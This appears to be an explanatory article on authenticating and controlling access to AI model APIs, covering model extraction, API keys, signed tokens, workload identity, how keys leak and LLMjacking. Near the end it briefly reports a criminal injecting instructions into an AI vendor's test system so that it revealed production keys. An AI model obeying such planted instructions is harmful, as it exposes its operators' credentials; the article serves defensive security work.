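# Access control and authentication for AI model APIs

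## Model APIs, extraction and the three kinds of attacker

A model API is an interface through which programs send inputs, such as text or images, over the internet to an AI model and receive its outputs. The model runs on the servers of the provider, the organisation that operates the model and its API. This lets the provider sell use of the model without giving customers the model's files. The fee usually depends on how much text is sent and received.

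Access control determines who may send requests and what each sender may do. Providers need it for billing, for privacy and to keep the service running. They also need it because every answer reveals a little about the model. Someone who collects enough answers can train a second model to give similar ones, and so get much of what the provider sells without touching its files. Security guides recommend access control as a defence against this copying, known as model extraction. Whether it helps depends mostly on who the attacker is: a stranger, a thief with someone else's key or a paying customer, all of whom face the same checks.

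### The path of one request

Suppose a furniture shop rents a language model to answer questions on its website. When a visitor asks whether a table will fit through a narrow door, the shop's program sends the question to the model's provider in an API request. The provider can reject the request at five points before the model runs. At a sixth point, after the model runs, the provider can decide how much of the output to return.

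The shop's program begins by opening a connection, nearly always with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic so that nobody along the route can read or alter it. TLS rests on three tools that turn up all over access control:

- A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice work back from the hash to a long random input or find two inputs that share one.
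- A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed exactly this message.
- A certificate is a file that ties a public key to a name, such as the provider's web domain, under the signature of an authority that the other side already trusts.

In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. The shop's program can use it to check that it has reached the real provider, but the provider gets very little information about the shop. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, so the provider can reject callers without a valid one before it reads any request.

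Each connection also has a source address, the number that identifies a machine or network on the internet. The provider can accept requests only from addresses on an allowlist, or refuse addresses in countries it does not serve. This check is easy to run, but the provider sees only the address of the last machine on the route, so a caller can hide their location by sending requests through a rented server in another country.

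Next, the provider checks the credential, which for most model APIs is an API key, a long random string that the shop's program attaches to each request. The provider looks up the string to find the shop's account. (A careful provider stores only a hash of each key, so that someone who copies the database gets no working keys.) This step is authentication, which means checking that a caller is who it says it is. An ordinary API key is a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever holds it, so the provider has confirmed only that the caller holds the shop's key. If the key is missing or wrong, the server normally answers with the status code 401, which is officially labelled "Unauthorized" even though it signals failed authentication.

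Authorisation determines what an authenticated caller may do. The shop's key might give access to a cheap general model but not a restricted one, and might allow questions but not changes to the billing details. An API usually returns code 403 when it refuses a request for lack of authorisation. *Access Controls*, from the American research organisation RAND, puts identification before both steps: a user claims an identity, authentication verifies the claim, and authorisation grants or denies the request. An API key combines identification and authentication, because the same string names the account and proves the caller's claim to it.

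The provider then compares the request with the account's quota, which may limit requests per minute, text per day or spending per month. Quotas keep the service from overloading and slow down anyone who needs many answers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes free security guidance, treats this second use as the main one for AI systems. OWASP's *Input threats* gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions, which would take about seven days at one a minute. An attacker with a hundred accounts, each keeping to the same limit, would finish in under two hours. OWASP therefore suggests capping the total across all callers as well as limiting each one.

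If the request passes, the model runs. Before sending the reply, the provider can filter it or leave out details such as confidence scores, which some models output as a measure of certainty. OWASP lists hiding those scores among its general controls because many attacks depend on detailed output. Once the shop has the reply, no technical check prevents it from showing the reply to the visitor, storing it, or using it to train its own model, though the contract may forbid using it for training.

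OWASP advises providers to check access at the API gateway (the server that receives all incoming requests), in the application behind it, and again at the endpoint where the model runs. If only the gateway checked keys, anyone who found a forgotten test server connected directly to the endpoint could query the model without a key. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also include firewalls, gateways and network segmentation, which splits a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. OWASP also advises providers to log both failed and successful attempts, and to temporarily block a user after repeated failures.

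The shop's staff create, limit and revoke API keys through a console account, a human login that lies outside this path. Anyone who controls the account can make new keys, so a weak password there undoes the protection of a strong key elsewhere. Two-step authentication, which asks for a second proof besides the password, belongs on this login rather than on API requests, because a program that sends thousands of requests an hour cannot stop to type in a code from a phone. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance for organisations that run AI systems, similarly distinguishes users from administrators and requires multi-factor authentication for administrative access.

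### Copying the answers and copying the files

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or of some of its abilities, from its answers to queries. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes the procedure in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In that description, which the threat-sharing project MISP reproduces, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and collects the answers in a dataset. The answers serve as labels, the "right answers" from which a separate model learns offline to mimic the original. An attacker who wanted to copy the furniture shop's assistant would write thousands of questions about furniture, save each reply with its question and train a model on the pairs. The number of queries depends on how much of the model the attacker wants to copy, and OWASP describes it as proportional to the diversity of the inputs.

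Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do it with their own models to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large, expensive one. Distillation without permission is a form of extraction. Extraction is hard to police largely because its requests can look exactly like those of permitted distillation. Permission depends on contracts, and a gateway can inspect only traffic.

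People extract models for different reasons. OWASP, which calls the attack "model exfiltration", mentions competitors who want the intellectual property and attackers who want a private copy on which they can test inputs meant to fool the original, without rate limits or monitoring. OWASP also cites a February 2026 warning by the AI company Anthropic that a copy may lack the original's safeguards against harmful content.

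Weight theft means copying the files that store a model's weights, also called its parameters, which are the numbers set by training. An attacker might do this by breaking into a storage server or bribing an employee, without ever calling the API. The copy is exact, so it includes abilities that nobody thought to query. Extraction can be done without breaking into anything, but it yields an imitation that is good only for the kinds of questions the attacker asked.

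In a credential attack, the attacker gets in with someone else's password, key or session. Their access depends on whose credential they use. An engineer's stolen password may open the weight files, while a customer's stolen key opens only the API. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists "Credential Access", the theft of account names and passwords, as a separate tactic from "Exfiltration", the theft of the AI system's data.

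### Three attackers at the API

An outsider has no credential, so a well-configured API rejects all of their requests with a 401. They can collect answers only if the checks have a fault or the owner deliberately leaves the service open, and OWASP counts both among the risks that remain after access control. For an open service, OWASP suggests that the provider estimate which requests come from the same user, based on source addresses or device fingerprints (combinations of technical details that distinguish one device from another). The provider can then apply a rate limit to each estimated user, though this is a poor substitute for accounts.

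The credential thief holds a key, password or session that belongs to a real customer, and looks like that customer to the provider. OWASP lists phishing, session hijacking, password theft and coercion as ways to gain access. Thieves also resell keys. MITRE notes that legitimate credentials make an adversary harder to detect and may let the adversary create more accounts. The thief's one disadvantage is that the real customer has established habits, receives the bill and can revoke the key.

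The account holder is an attacker who has signed up and received a key in the normal way, perhaps under a false name or through a front company. Authentication correctly matches the key to the account, but the account belongs to the attacker. OWASP's remark that authentication "confirms identity, not intent" is about AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, but it also applies to this customer. One party can also run many accounts, called an account network, to spread out its queries and keep access when some accounts are banned. Most of the large distillation campaigns that companies disclosed in 2026 used accounts that passed authentication.

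An attacker can move between these three positions. An outsider with a credit card can open an account in a few minutes, and an account holder who loses access may buy a stolen key. A strong barrier in one position therefore tends to push attackers to whichever of the others is easiest. The table assumes that each measure works as its designers intended.

| Measure | Outsider | Credential thief | Account holder |
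| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API key | Blocks every request | No effect: the key works for whoever holds it | No effect: the provider issued the key |
| Mutual TLS | Blocks the connection | Blocks a thief who has the API key but not the certificate's private key | No effect |
| Two-step authentication on the console account | Makes password guessing much harder | Blocks most uses of a stolen password; no effect on a stolen API key | No effect: the attacker has both proofs |
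| Allowlist of addresses | Blocks most requests early | Blocks a stolen key used from elsewhere | No effect if the customer writes the list |
| Identity check at sign-up | Makes it harder to become an account holder | No effect: the victim passed the check | Raises the price of each account; false papers or a front company may pass |
| Quota per account | Matters only where the service is open | Caps what one stolen key can yield | Slows each account; an account network multiplies the quota |
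| TLS | Keeps keys and replies from eavesdroppers | Closes one route to theft; no effect afterwards | No effect: replies arrive readable |
| Encryption of stored weights | Protects the files, not the answers | Protects the files, not the answers | Protects the files, not the answers |
| Less detail in replies | Nothing to withhold | Each answer teaches less | Each answer teaches less, to honest customers as well |
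| Monitoring of queries | Shows failed attempts | May show a break with the owner's habits | May show a pattern, though honest heavy use can look similar |

The listed defences that have any effect against an account holder change the price of an account or the number, content or detail of the answers, not the strength of the credential.

### What OWASP, MITRE and RAND recommend

Published guidance often fails to distinguish extraction from weight theft, which can easily lead readers to the wrong remedy. The clearest case is ML05, the entry on model theft in OWASP's list of the ten main security problems of machine learning. OWASP (2023) defines model theft as an attack in which someone "gains access to the model's parameters". It recommends encrypting the model's code, training data and other sensitive information, and strict access control, such as two-factor authentication (which requires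 two different kinds of proof of identity). Its other suggestions are backups, code that is hard to reverse engineer, watermarks, patents or trade secrets, and monitoring of the model's use. In the accompanying scenario, an attacker working for a competitor doesn't query an API but reverse engineers the model, either by disassembling its binary code or by gaining access to its training data and algorithm.

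For files, encryption and two-factor authentication are sensible advice. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the decryption key has nothing usable, and a second login step on an engineer's account makes a stolen password much less valuable. (Backups are an odd inclusion, since a copied model is still there. They help only if the thief also deletes it.)

The same two measures, encryption and two-factor authentication, do very little against a customer who is extracting the model. The provider has to run the model to answer a query, however the stored weights are protected, and TLS delivers the answer to the customer in readable form. The customer also holds the account and can supply the second factor. Two-factor authentication does help against an extractor who has only a stolen console password, but that is a credential attack. Of OWASP's suggestions for ML05, monitoring is the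 most applicable to permitted queries, and legal protection may give the provider grounds to act afterwards. Citing ML05 as support for two-factor authentication against extraction reads too much into it. OWASP also still marks the list as a draft under frequent modification.

OWASP's other texts treat the distinction unevenly. *LLM10*, its entry on the theft of large language models, groups models that someone has "physically stolen" with parameters "extracted to create a functional equivalent". OWASP's page on input threats is much more careful, and treats copying a model through use and leaking it directly, during development or in operation, as separate threats. The page states that OWASP's access control for models restricts who can query and does not protect a stored file. OWASP claims only that this control reduces the number of potential attackers. It concedes that extraction is "typically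 hard to protect against" if an attacker has access and the model allows intensive use.

MITRE has a separate mitigation for each problem. AML.M0019, "Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production", covers the live service. According to PromptRiskDB, a public database that reproduces MITRE's entries, MITRE recommends that users verify their identities before they reach a production model, that API endpoints require authentication, and that queries be monitored against the usage policies. AML.M0005 covers models and data at rest, through access controls on internal model registries and limits on internal access to production models. PromptRiskDB lists theft of intellectual property and collection of AI files from the victim's systems among the attacks under AML.M0005.

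PromptRiskDB lists eleven attack techniques for AML.M0019, and its wording implies stronger protection against some than others. Access controls "can prevent" an adversary from disabling the system with excessive queries, but they can only "reduce an adversary's ability" to build an accurate proxy model, MITRE's term for an imitation that an attacker trains. The entry on exfiltration through the API concerns adversaries with "unrestricted" access, though an account holder's restricted access may also be enough to exfiltrate.

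RAND's guide sorts its controls by stage of the AI lifecycle and, in the full version, names the threats that each one mitigates. For models in products that outside customers use, RAND recommends a unique API token for each application and the minimum necessary privileges, and ties this to ML05. It ties request limits only to overuse of resources, denial of service and abuse of business processes. This seems backwards for extraction by an account holder. A unique token lets the provider see whose queries these are, which helps with monitoring and with cutting someone off, but it is the limit that slows the copying. OWASP lists rate limits as a control against extraction. RAND's narrower baseline list for such products omits them. The ML05 label may be part of the problem, because RAND also ties it to encrypting the weights and restricting them to authorised personnel, so one code covers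 both extraction through the API and theft of the files.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE team's framework for securing AI systems in US federal agencies, is the clearest source on the account holder as attacker. It distinguishes an attacker who extracts a trained model directly from one who learns enough about it to build a functionally equivalent copy. For insecure APIs, it recommends robust authentication and authorisation, encryption and input validation. The first risk it lists as remaining after these measures is that authorised users may abuse their access. To catch them, a provider has to look at what they ask and how much. OWASP warns that even heavy use across an unusually wide range of inputs always needs further analysis, because it may be benign.

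## API keys, tokens and signed requests

The simplest way to authenticate a program is to have it send a secret with every request. Stronger methods make the secret expire within hours, or let the program prove that it holds a secret without sending it.

### API keys

When the furniture shop's developer creates a key in the console, the provider's server uses a cryptographic random number generator to produce a long, unpredictable string. A provider that keeps only the hash can show the key just once, because it can't recover the key later. OpenAI shows each key only once. According to OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform*, later requests for the key return a redacted value, so a customer who loses a key has to create another.

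The shop's program sends the key in a header of each request, after the words "Authorization: Bearer". The server hashes the key and searches its database for that hash. If it finds a match, it looks up the account, its permissions and the key's expiry date.

A random 256-bit key has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible values. Guessing through the API is hopeless because every guess requires a request. An attacker who has stolen the database of hashes can guess much faster by hashing candidates on their own hardware and comparing the results. An Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computes about 27 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common fast hash function. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the card even beats data-centre AI chips at this work. A billion of these cards would still need about 7 × 10^49 years on average to find one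 particular key.

Passwords are much weaker because people choose them. If a password is among the ten billion most likely guesses and the server stored it with SHA-256, one graphics card could try the whole list in less than half a second. Providers therefore hash passwords with a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt, which repeats its work an adjustable number of times. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a post on a forum for password-cracking software, reported about 9,900 guesses a second per card with bcrypt at 1,024 rounds. At that speed, one card would take nearly twelve days to try the same list.

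*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires passwords to be hashed with an adjustable amount of computation and a salt, a random value that gives equal passwords different hashes. For secrets that a machine generates at random, such as recovery codes, NIST requires only an approved hash function. OWASP requires a salt for such codes only if they have less than 112 bits of randomness. Neither rule was written for API keys, but a 256-bit key is well above that threshold. A slow hash would also delay every request, because the server has to compute it each time. If each key had its own salt, the server couldn't look up a key by its hash without first knowing whose key it was.

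An API key is a bearer credential, so its main weakness is that anyone who steals it can use it. Every request includes the key, and every machine that sends requests stores it in its settings. The key should never be in a web page, because anyone who uses the page can read its code, as Anthropic's *Authentication* points out. A shop's web page, for example, should send a visitor's question to the shop's own server, which holds the key and calls the model.

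### Signed tokens

An API key is meaningless without the provider's database. A JSON Web Token (JWT) instead contains the facts that the server needs, with a signature to show who vouches for them. It has three parts, separated by dots: a header, a set of claims and the signature. Decoded, a token for the shop's program might look like this:

```
header:     alg = ES256,  kid = key-7
claims:     iss = shop-cloud        (who issued the token)
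            sub = website-assistant (whom it describes)
            aud = model-provider    (who should accept it)
            iat = 1789041600        (issued 12:00 UTC, 10 September 2026)
            exp = 1789045200        (expires 13:00 UTC the same day)
signature:  computed by the issuer over the header and claims
```

Anyone can read the claims, since the encoding isn't encryption. But if someone changes "website-assistant" to "administrator", the signature no longer matches.

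OpenAI accepts JWTs from cloud platforms as proof of identity, and its *Workload identity token exchange* lists what the server checks. The header must name a supported algorithm and a known key, and the signature must match that key. The issuer and audience must be the expected ones, and the token must not have expired. Without the audience check, any service that received the token could pass it on to another service and pose as the token's original holder. The server must also refuse the algorithm value "none", which the JWT format allows for unsigned tokens, because anyone can forge a token that needs no signature.

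JWTs are fast because a server that trusts the signature can skip the database. But a cancelled token keeps working until it expires, unless the server also keeps a list of cancelled tokens, which is a large part of why tokens have short lives. A JWT sent as an access credential is usually still a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy until it expires.

### OAuth and agents that act for a user

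OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. Suppose the shop's manager wants an AI agent to read the delivery calendar:

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the calendar's authorization server, with a request for one scope (a named permission), in this case to read the calendar.
2. The manager logs in there and approves the request. The agent never sees the password.
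3. The authorization server sends the agent a one-time code through the browser.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, which might last an hour and allow nothing except reading the calendar. It may also get a refresh token, a longer-lived secret for obtaining new access tokens.
5. The agent sends the access token with each request to the calendar.

Someone who intercepts the code in step 3 could try to exchange it before the agent does. An extension called PKCE prevents this. The agent sends the hash of a random value in step 1 and the value itself in step 4, so the code is useless to anyone who has only seen the hash.

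The approval in step 2 ties the token to a particular person's permissions. An agent with only its own identity lacks that tie. If the shop's assistant is allowed to read every order, a visitor might talk it into revealing a stranger's. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them. Molleti, in *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, expects such bugs around Anthropic's newer login for programs, because the login identifies the program but not the user the program acts for. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a beta feature that lets administrators map an automated job in Codex, the company's coding agent, to either a ChatGPT user or a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

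### Signing the request itself

With request signing, the program uses its secret to compute a signature and sends only the signature. The usual tool is an HMAC, a hash that mixes in a secret key, so that only someone with the key can compute or check it. In simplified form:

```
signature = HMAC(secret, method + path + time + hash(body))
```

The method is the type of request (such as GET or POST), the path is the address on the server, and the body contains the question to the model. The program sends these with the signature and a public identifier for its key. The server uses the identifier to find its own copy of the secret, recalculates the signature and checks that the two match. An eavesdropper who sees the whole request cannot work out the secret, because reversing an HMAC is infeasible in practice. If the eavesdropper changes a word in the question, the hash of the body changes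 and the signature no longer matches.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a more elaborate version called Signature Version 4. AWS first arranges the request in a standard form, with the query string and selected headers as well as the method, path and body hash. It then derives a temporary key from the secret in four steps:

```
day_key     = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
region_key  = HMAC(day_key, region)
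service_key = HMAC(region_key, service)
signing_key = HMAC(service_key, "aws4_request")

signature   = HMAC(signing_key,
                   algorithm + time + date/region/service + SHA256(request))
```

Someone who obtained the signing key could sign requests for only one service, in one region, on one day, and could not derive the secret from it.

An eavesdropper can still replay a signed request by sending an exact copy of it. AWS limits this by rejecting most requests that arrive more than five minutes after their timestamp, which the attacker can't change without breaking the signature. For its storage service, S3, AWS allows 15 minutes and warns that an attacker can alter any unsigned part of the request in that window. Replaying a request to a model API gets the attacker at most another answer to the same question, which is of little use for extraction, though the customer may be charged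 for it.

To check a signed request, the server repeats the signing calculation, so it needs the secret itself or a key derived from it. It therefore can't store only a hash, as it can for an API key, and anyone who stole the secrets could sign as any customer. AWS offers a variant that avoids this problem, in which the customer signs with a private key and AWS stores only the public key.

Signing is also easy to get wrong, because both sides have to arrange the request in exactly the same bytes, down to the order of the headers. AWS tells developers to let its own software do the signing if they can. In July 2025, it added simpler API keys to Bedrock, its service for access to AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces API keys for streamlined development* (2025) describes a short-term and a long-term type. According to AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock*, the short-term key is a web address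 signed in advance with Signature Version 4. It works as a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

### Tokens tied to a private key

A program can also keep the convenience of a token and prove on each request that it is the token's rightful holder. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard for this, also known as RFC 9449:

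1. The program generates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key, ideally in hardware that cannot export it.
2. When it asks for an access token, it attaches a proof, a small JWT that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key. The authorization server ties the access token to that public key.
3. For every later request, the program signs a new proof with the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
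4. The server checks all of these. It also checks that the public key in the proof is the one to which the token is tied.

An attacker who finds the access token in a log file can't complete step 3, because signing a valid proof requires the private key. If they sign a proof with their own key, it fails the last check.

If the thief captures a proof along with the token, they can replay it, but only to the same address and with the same method. Fett and colleagues therefore require servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. Servers can also reject a proof whose identifier they have already seen, although this is hard when many servers answer at one address without sharing records. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so an attacker who could alter it in transit could change the question. DPoP relies on TLS to prevent that, whereas a signature over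 the body would let the server detect the change.

Malicious code on the customer's own machine is a bigger problem, because it can request valid proofs even if it can't copy the private key. It can also give some of them future dates for use elsewhere. The standard gives the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and takes them home to get around the bank's audit controls. A server can block proofs prepared in advance by requiring each one to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server supplied.

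OpenAI's short-lived tokens are plain bearer tokens that don't use DPoP, even when the customer's program obtains them with a certificate over mutual TLS. OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately on each request, so it doesn't tie the token to the certificate used to obtain it.

### Replacing the lasting key with a platform's identity

All the methods so far require the program to have a first secret, which someone usually has to create and copy to a server, where it may stay for years. Workload identity federation avoids this for programs that run on a cloud platform. The platform started the program, so it can confirm the program's identity.

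An administrator first tells the model provider which platform to trust and which of that platform's programs may act as which service account. When the shop's program starts on Google Cloud, it requests an identity token, a JWT signed by Google, from an internal service called the metadata server. OpenAI tells customers not to create or download a service account key for this. The program sends the JWT to the provider, which checks the signature and claims and returns a short-lived access token. The program repeats the exchange whenever it needs a new token.

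The arrangement's security depends heavily on how precisely the administrator describes the program. OpenAI's example uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a company's code. One condition requires the job to come from the repository "my-org/my-repo", and a second requires it to run on the main branch, the official version of the code. Without the second condition, anyone who could run a job on any branch of the repository could get a token. OpenAI recommends exact matches over broad patterns and rejects the exchange if more than one enabled rule fits.

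Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes nearly the same procedure, with different time limits. An administrator can set the access token to last from one minute to 24 hours, and the default is one hour. Anthropic also caps the token's life at twice the time left on the platform's JWT, with a minimum of one minute. OpenAI's limit is one hour, and its token never outlives the JWT. If the shop's JWT has ten minutes left, the program gets at most ten minutes from OpenAI and twenty from Anthropic. According to the *Tutorial* from Defakto, an identity software company, Anthropic also supports limiting each JWT to a single exchange, so a thief can't use a copy afterwards.

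Customers who move to federation can keep using an old API key without noticing, because Anthropic's client software uses a key in the machine's settings instead of federation. Anthropic advises customers to remove the key from every machine, confirm that the program has switched to federation, and then delete the key. OpenAI's Codex uses federation even when a key is stored.

A lasting secret can also remain in the step before a token exchange. In WSO2's guide *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, an AI agent logs in to WSO2's identity server with an ID and a secret, then exchanges the resulting JWT for a token from Anthropic. The agent no longer needs an Anthropic key, but anyone who steals its secret can obtain new tokens. Anthropic warns of this weakness in its documentation.

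### What the four providers offer

By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon still offered API keys, but for production systems they were encouraging customers to use credentials that expire or belong to a named identity.

| Provider | Lasting credential | Short-lived credential | Signed requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | API key, expiry optional | Federated token, up to 1 hour | No |
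| Anthropic | API key, expiry optional | Federated token, 1 minute to 24 hours; 1-hour token for registered iOS and macOS apps | No |
| Google, Gemini API | "Auth key" tied to a service account | Google Cloud's own credentials, for programs on that platform | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | Long-term API key with an expiry date; ordinary AWS access keys | Short-term API key, up to 12 hours; temporary AWS credentials | Yes, with AWS credentials |

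Google made the biggest change to its keys in 2026. Its standard keys identify a project to bill but not the caller. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* describes the security company's February disclosure that some of these keys, which developers had published for services such as Maps, could silently gain access to Gemini. Google now creates auth keys by default and rejects standard keys that have no restrictions. It also announced that the Gemini API would reject all standard keys from September 2026. The consultancy DoiT reports that Google recommends federation and assigned roles over keys of any kind for programs on Google Cloud.

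Amazon is stricter about long-term keys than the other three. AWS's *API keys* recommends long-term keys only for exploration and tells customers to use short-term keys in production.

### Scopes, expiry, rotation and revocation

A credential's scopes limit what a thief can do with it. RAND repeats OWASP's advice to deny access by default. By contrast, OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* says that a new key belonging to a user gets "All" permissions unless its creator chooses "Restricted" or "Read Only". Scopes on a key can narrow its owner's permissions but never extend them. They are worth setting because they can keep a thief away from stored files or account settings. They do little against extraction, because an extractor only needs permission to send questions and receive answers, which the shop's program can't do without.

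Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works. Anthropic offers key lifetimes of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or "Never", and nobody can change the choice later. An organisation can set a maximum, which also removes "Never". A 30-day key stolen at a random moment in its life works for another 15 days on average, compared with half an hour for a one-hour token. AWS customers can write a policy that refuses new long-term keys with lifetimes above a limit such as 90 days.

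Rotation means replacing a credential without waiting for evidence of theft. NIST forbids forcing users to change passwords periodically, while Anthropic recommends rotating API keys periodically. These positions are compatible because people who must keep changing a password tend to pick small variations on the old one, whereas each new API key is as random as the last. To rotate a key without interrupting the service, the developer creates a new key, installs it, confirms that requests succeed and only then deletes the old one.

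After a leak, replacing the key before disabling it gives the thief extra time. Google recommends this order in its checklist for leaked keys so that the customer's application doesn't go down. That is reasonable if the replacement takes minutes, but if it takes days and the thief is running up the bill, the customer may do better to disable the key immediately and accept an outage. Anthropic lets customers re-enable a disabled key, so they can reverse a hasty decision.

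OpenAI's *API Overview* states that revoking a key takes effect within a few seconds, although most other changes to a key can take 15 minutes or longer. Customers cannot directly revoke Bedrock's short-term keys. AWS tells them to end the session that created the key, or to attach a policy that bars the identity behind it from using such keys.

Departing employees are a common reason to revoke API keys. Anthropic's personal keys stop working automatically when their owner leaves the organisation. Its older workspace keys keep working after their creator leaves, so someone has to remember to revoke them.

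### A separate credential for each caller

If the shop's website, stock system and test programs all share one key, the shop can't cut off one without cutting off the others. Separate credentials let it give the test programs a smaller budget and fewer permissions, and revoke a leaked key without taking the website down. They also let the logs show which system sent each request, which can help explain a sudden rise in questions at three in the morning. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* recommends a key for each type of application partly because this helps with investigating a suspected theft.

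For tracing requests, the identity behind a credential matters more than the secret. Anthropic records which program acted as which service account, and that record continues when the tokens change every hour. AWS logs every API call but omits the key so that nobody can steal it from the log. Google notes, however, that its usage statistics for service accounts leave out requests made with its new auth keys, even though each key belongs to a service account.

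At Anthropic, API keys and federated tokens share the limits of their workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account, so creating more keys in a workspace doesn't raise its limits.

The table shows what a thief gains from each item alone, assuming nobody notices the theft and no allowlist or other check blocks the thief.

| What the thief has | What they can do | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
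| API key without expiry | Everything the key permits | Until someone revokes it |
| API key with a 30-day expiry | Everything the key permits | At most 30 days |
| Database of hashed 256-bit API keys | Nothing | – |
| OAuth access token | Calls within its scopes | Until it expires, often about an hour |
| OAuth refresh token, not tied to a private key | Obtain new access tokens, if the client needs no other secret | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
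| Federated token from OpenAI | Calls that the service account and rule permit | At most 1 hour |
| Federated token from Anthropic | Calls that the service account and rule permit | 1 hour by default, at most 24 |
| Short-term Bedrock key | Bedrock calls in one region, with its creator's permissions | At most 12 hours |
| Secret for signing requests | Sign any request its owner could | Until someone revokes it |
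| One signed AWS request | Repeat it, and alter any unsigned parts | Usually 5 minutes; 15 for S3 |
| DPoP token without the private key | Nothing, if the server enforces DPoP | – |
| DPoP token and one captured proof | Repeat a call to the same address, perhaps with another body | Seconds or minutes; not at all if the server rejects reused proofs |
| A cloud platform's identity token | Exchange it for an access token, if it is still unused or the provider allows reuse | Until it expires, plus any time left on the access token |
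| Control of the program's own machine | Obtain new tokens and have new proofs signed | As long as the control lasts |

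## How keys are stolen and resold

A 256-bit API key is too long to guess, so thieves find keys that customers have published by mistake or take them from customers' computers and cloud accounts. Many then sell the access, and some buyers want a model's answers as training data.

### Where keys leak

Public code is the best-known source of stolen keys. A developer writes a key into a program while testing it, then uploads the program to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, without removing the key. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such leaks, detected 23.8 million secrets in changes that developers published on GitHub in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. It found at least one secret in 4.6% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites these figures but warns that detection doesn't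 show whether a secret ever worked. The figures also include secrets other than AI keys, so they give little idea of how many usable AI keys are in public code.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, tested the keys they found. They searched a September 2025 archive of about 10 million popular websites, including the scripts that each home page loads, and found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key. They then sent OpenAI's server a harmless request with each one. The server accepted 181 keys, which appeared on 256 sites. The rest looked genuine, but someone had already revoked or replaced them. The true number of working AI keys on the web is almost certainly higher, because the team skipped inner pages and tested keys for only 14 services, of which OpenAI was the only specialist AI company. (They also found 283 working AWS keys, some of which may open Bedrock.)

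Many of these leaks do not appear in the source code. Before publishing a site, developers often run a build tool that merges dozens of scripts into one file, called a bundle. If the tool copies a key from the developer's private settings into the bundle, every visitor's browser downloads it. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the exposures in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, were in such bundles. Across all 14 services, the keys had been public for 12 months on average.

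Phone apps have a similar problem, since anyone can download an app's package and unpack it. *LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 did not properly stop outsiders from reaching the model. An app can have this flaw even if it contains no key. If it sends questions through the developer's server and that server doesn't check who is asking, a stranger can write a script that does the same. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes criminals who download every app package in the Google Play store to search for credentials. Paganini (2026) puts the number of apps at 1.8 million in *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*.

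Other thieves use malware. Anthropic found websites that offered cheap access to several AI models and persuaded visitors to install a credential harvester disguised as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The harvester sent the attacker every key and logged-in session on the visitor's machine. Resetting a stolen credential didn't help for long, because the harvester stayed on the machine and sent the new one too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold "discounted Claude" but passed customers' questions to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

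A cloud login can be worth more than an API key because the thief may be able to use it to create new keys. The cloud security company Sysdig traced one attack to working test credentials in public storage folders on AWS. The attacker used them to gain wider permissions, moved through 19 identities in the victim's account and then ran models on Bedrock. Red Sky Alliance describes a similar case from the security company Fortinet, in which an attacker used a leaked, long-lived AWS key with full administrator permissions to create a new user and subscribe the account to AI models through Amazon's marketplace.

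AI agents are a newer source of leaks. They often hold keys for the tools they use, and they write a lot of text. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents. At least one was in Anthropic's format. The scan only matched patterns, so some of the strings may be dummy keys.

Attackers can also trick an AI system into revealing its keys. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 inserted malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated test system, which then revealed the vendor's production keys for several model providers. In a follow-up campaign, someone using the same infrastructure tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days.

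### LLMjacking

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's credentials to run AI models at that person's expense. Sysdig dates it to May 2024. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which criminals use a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The bill grows much faster with LLMjacking because the attacker can send requests as fast as the provider's quota allows, while a cryptojacker can use only the hardware the victim has or rents.

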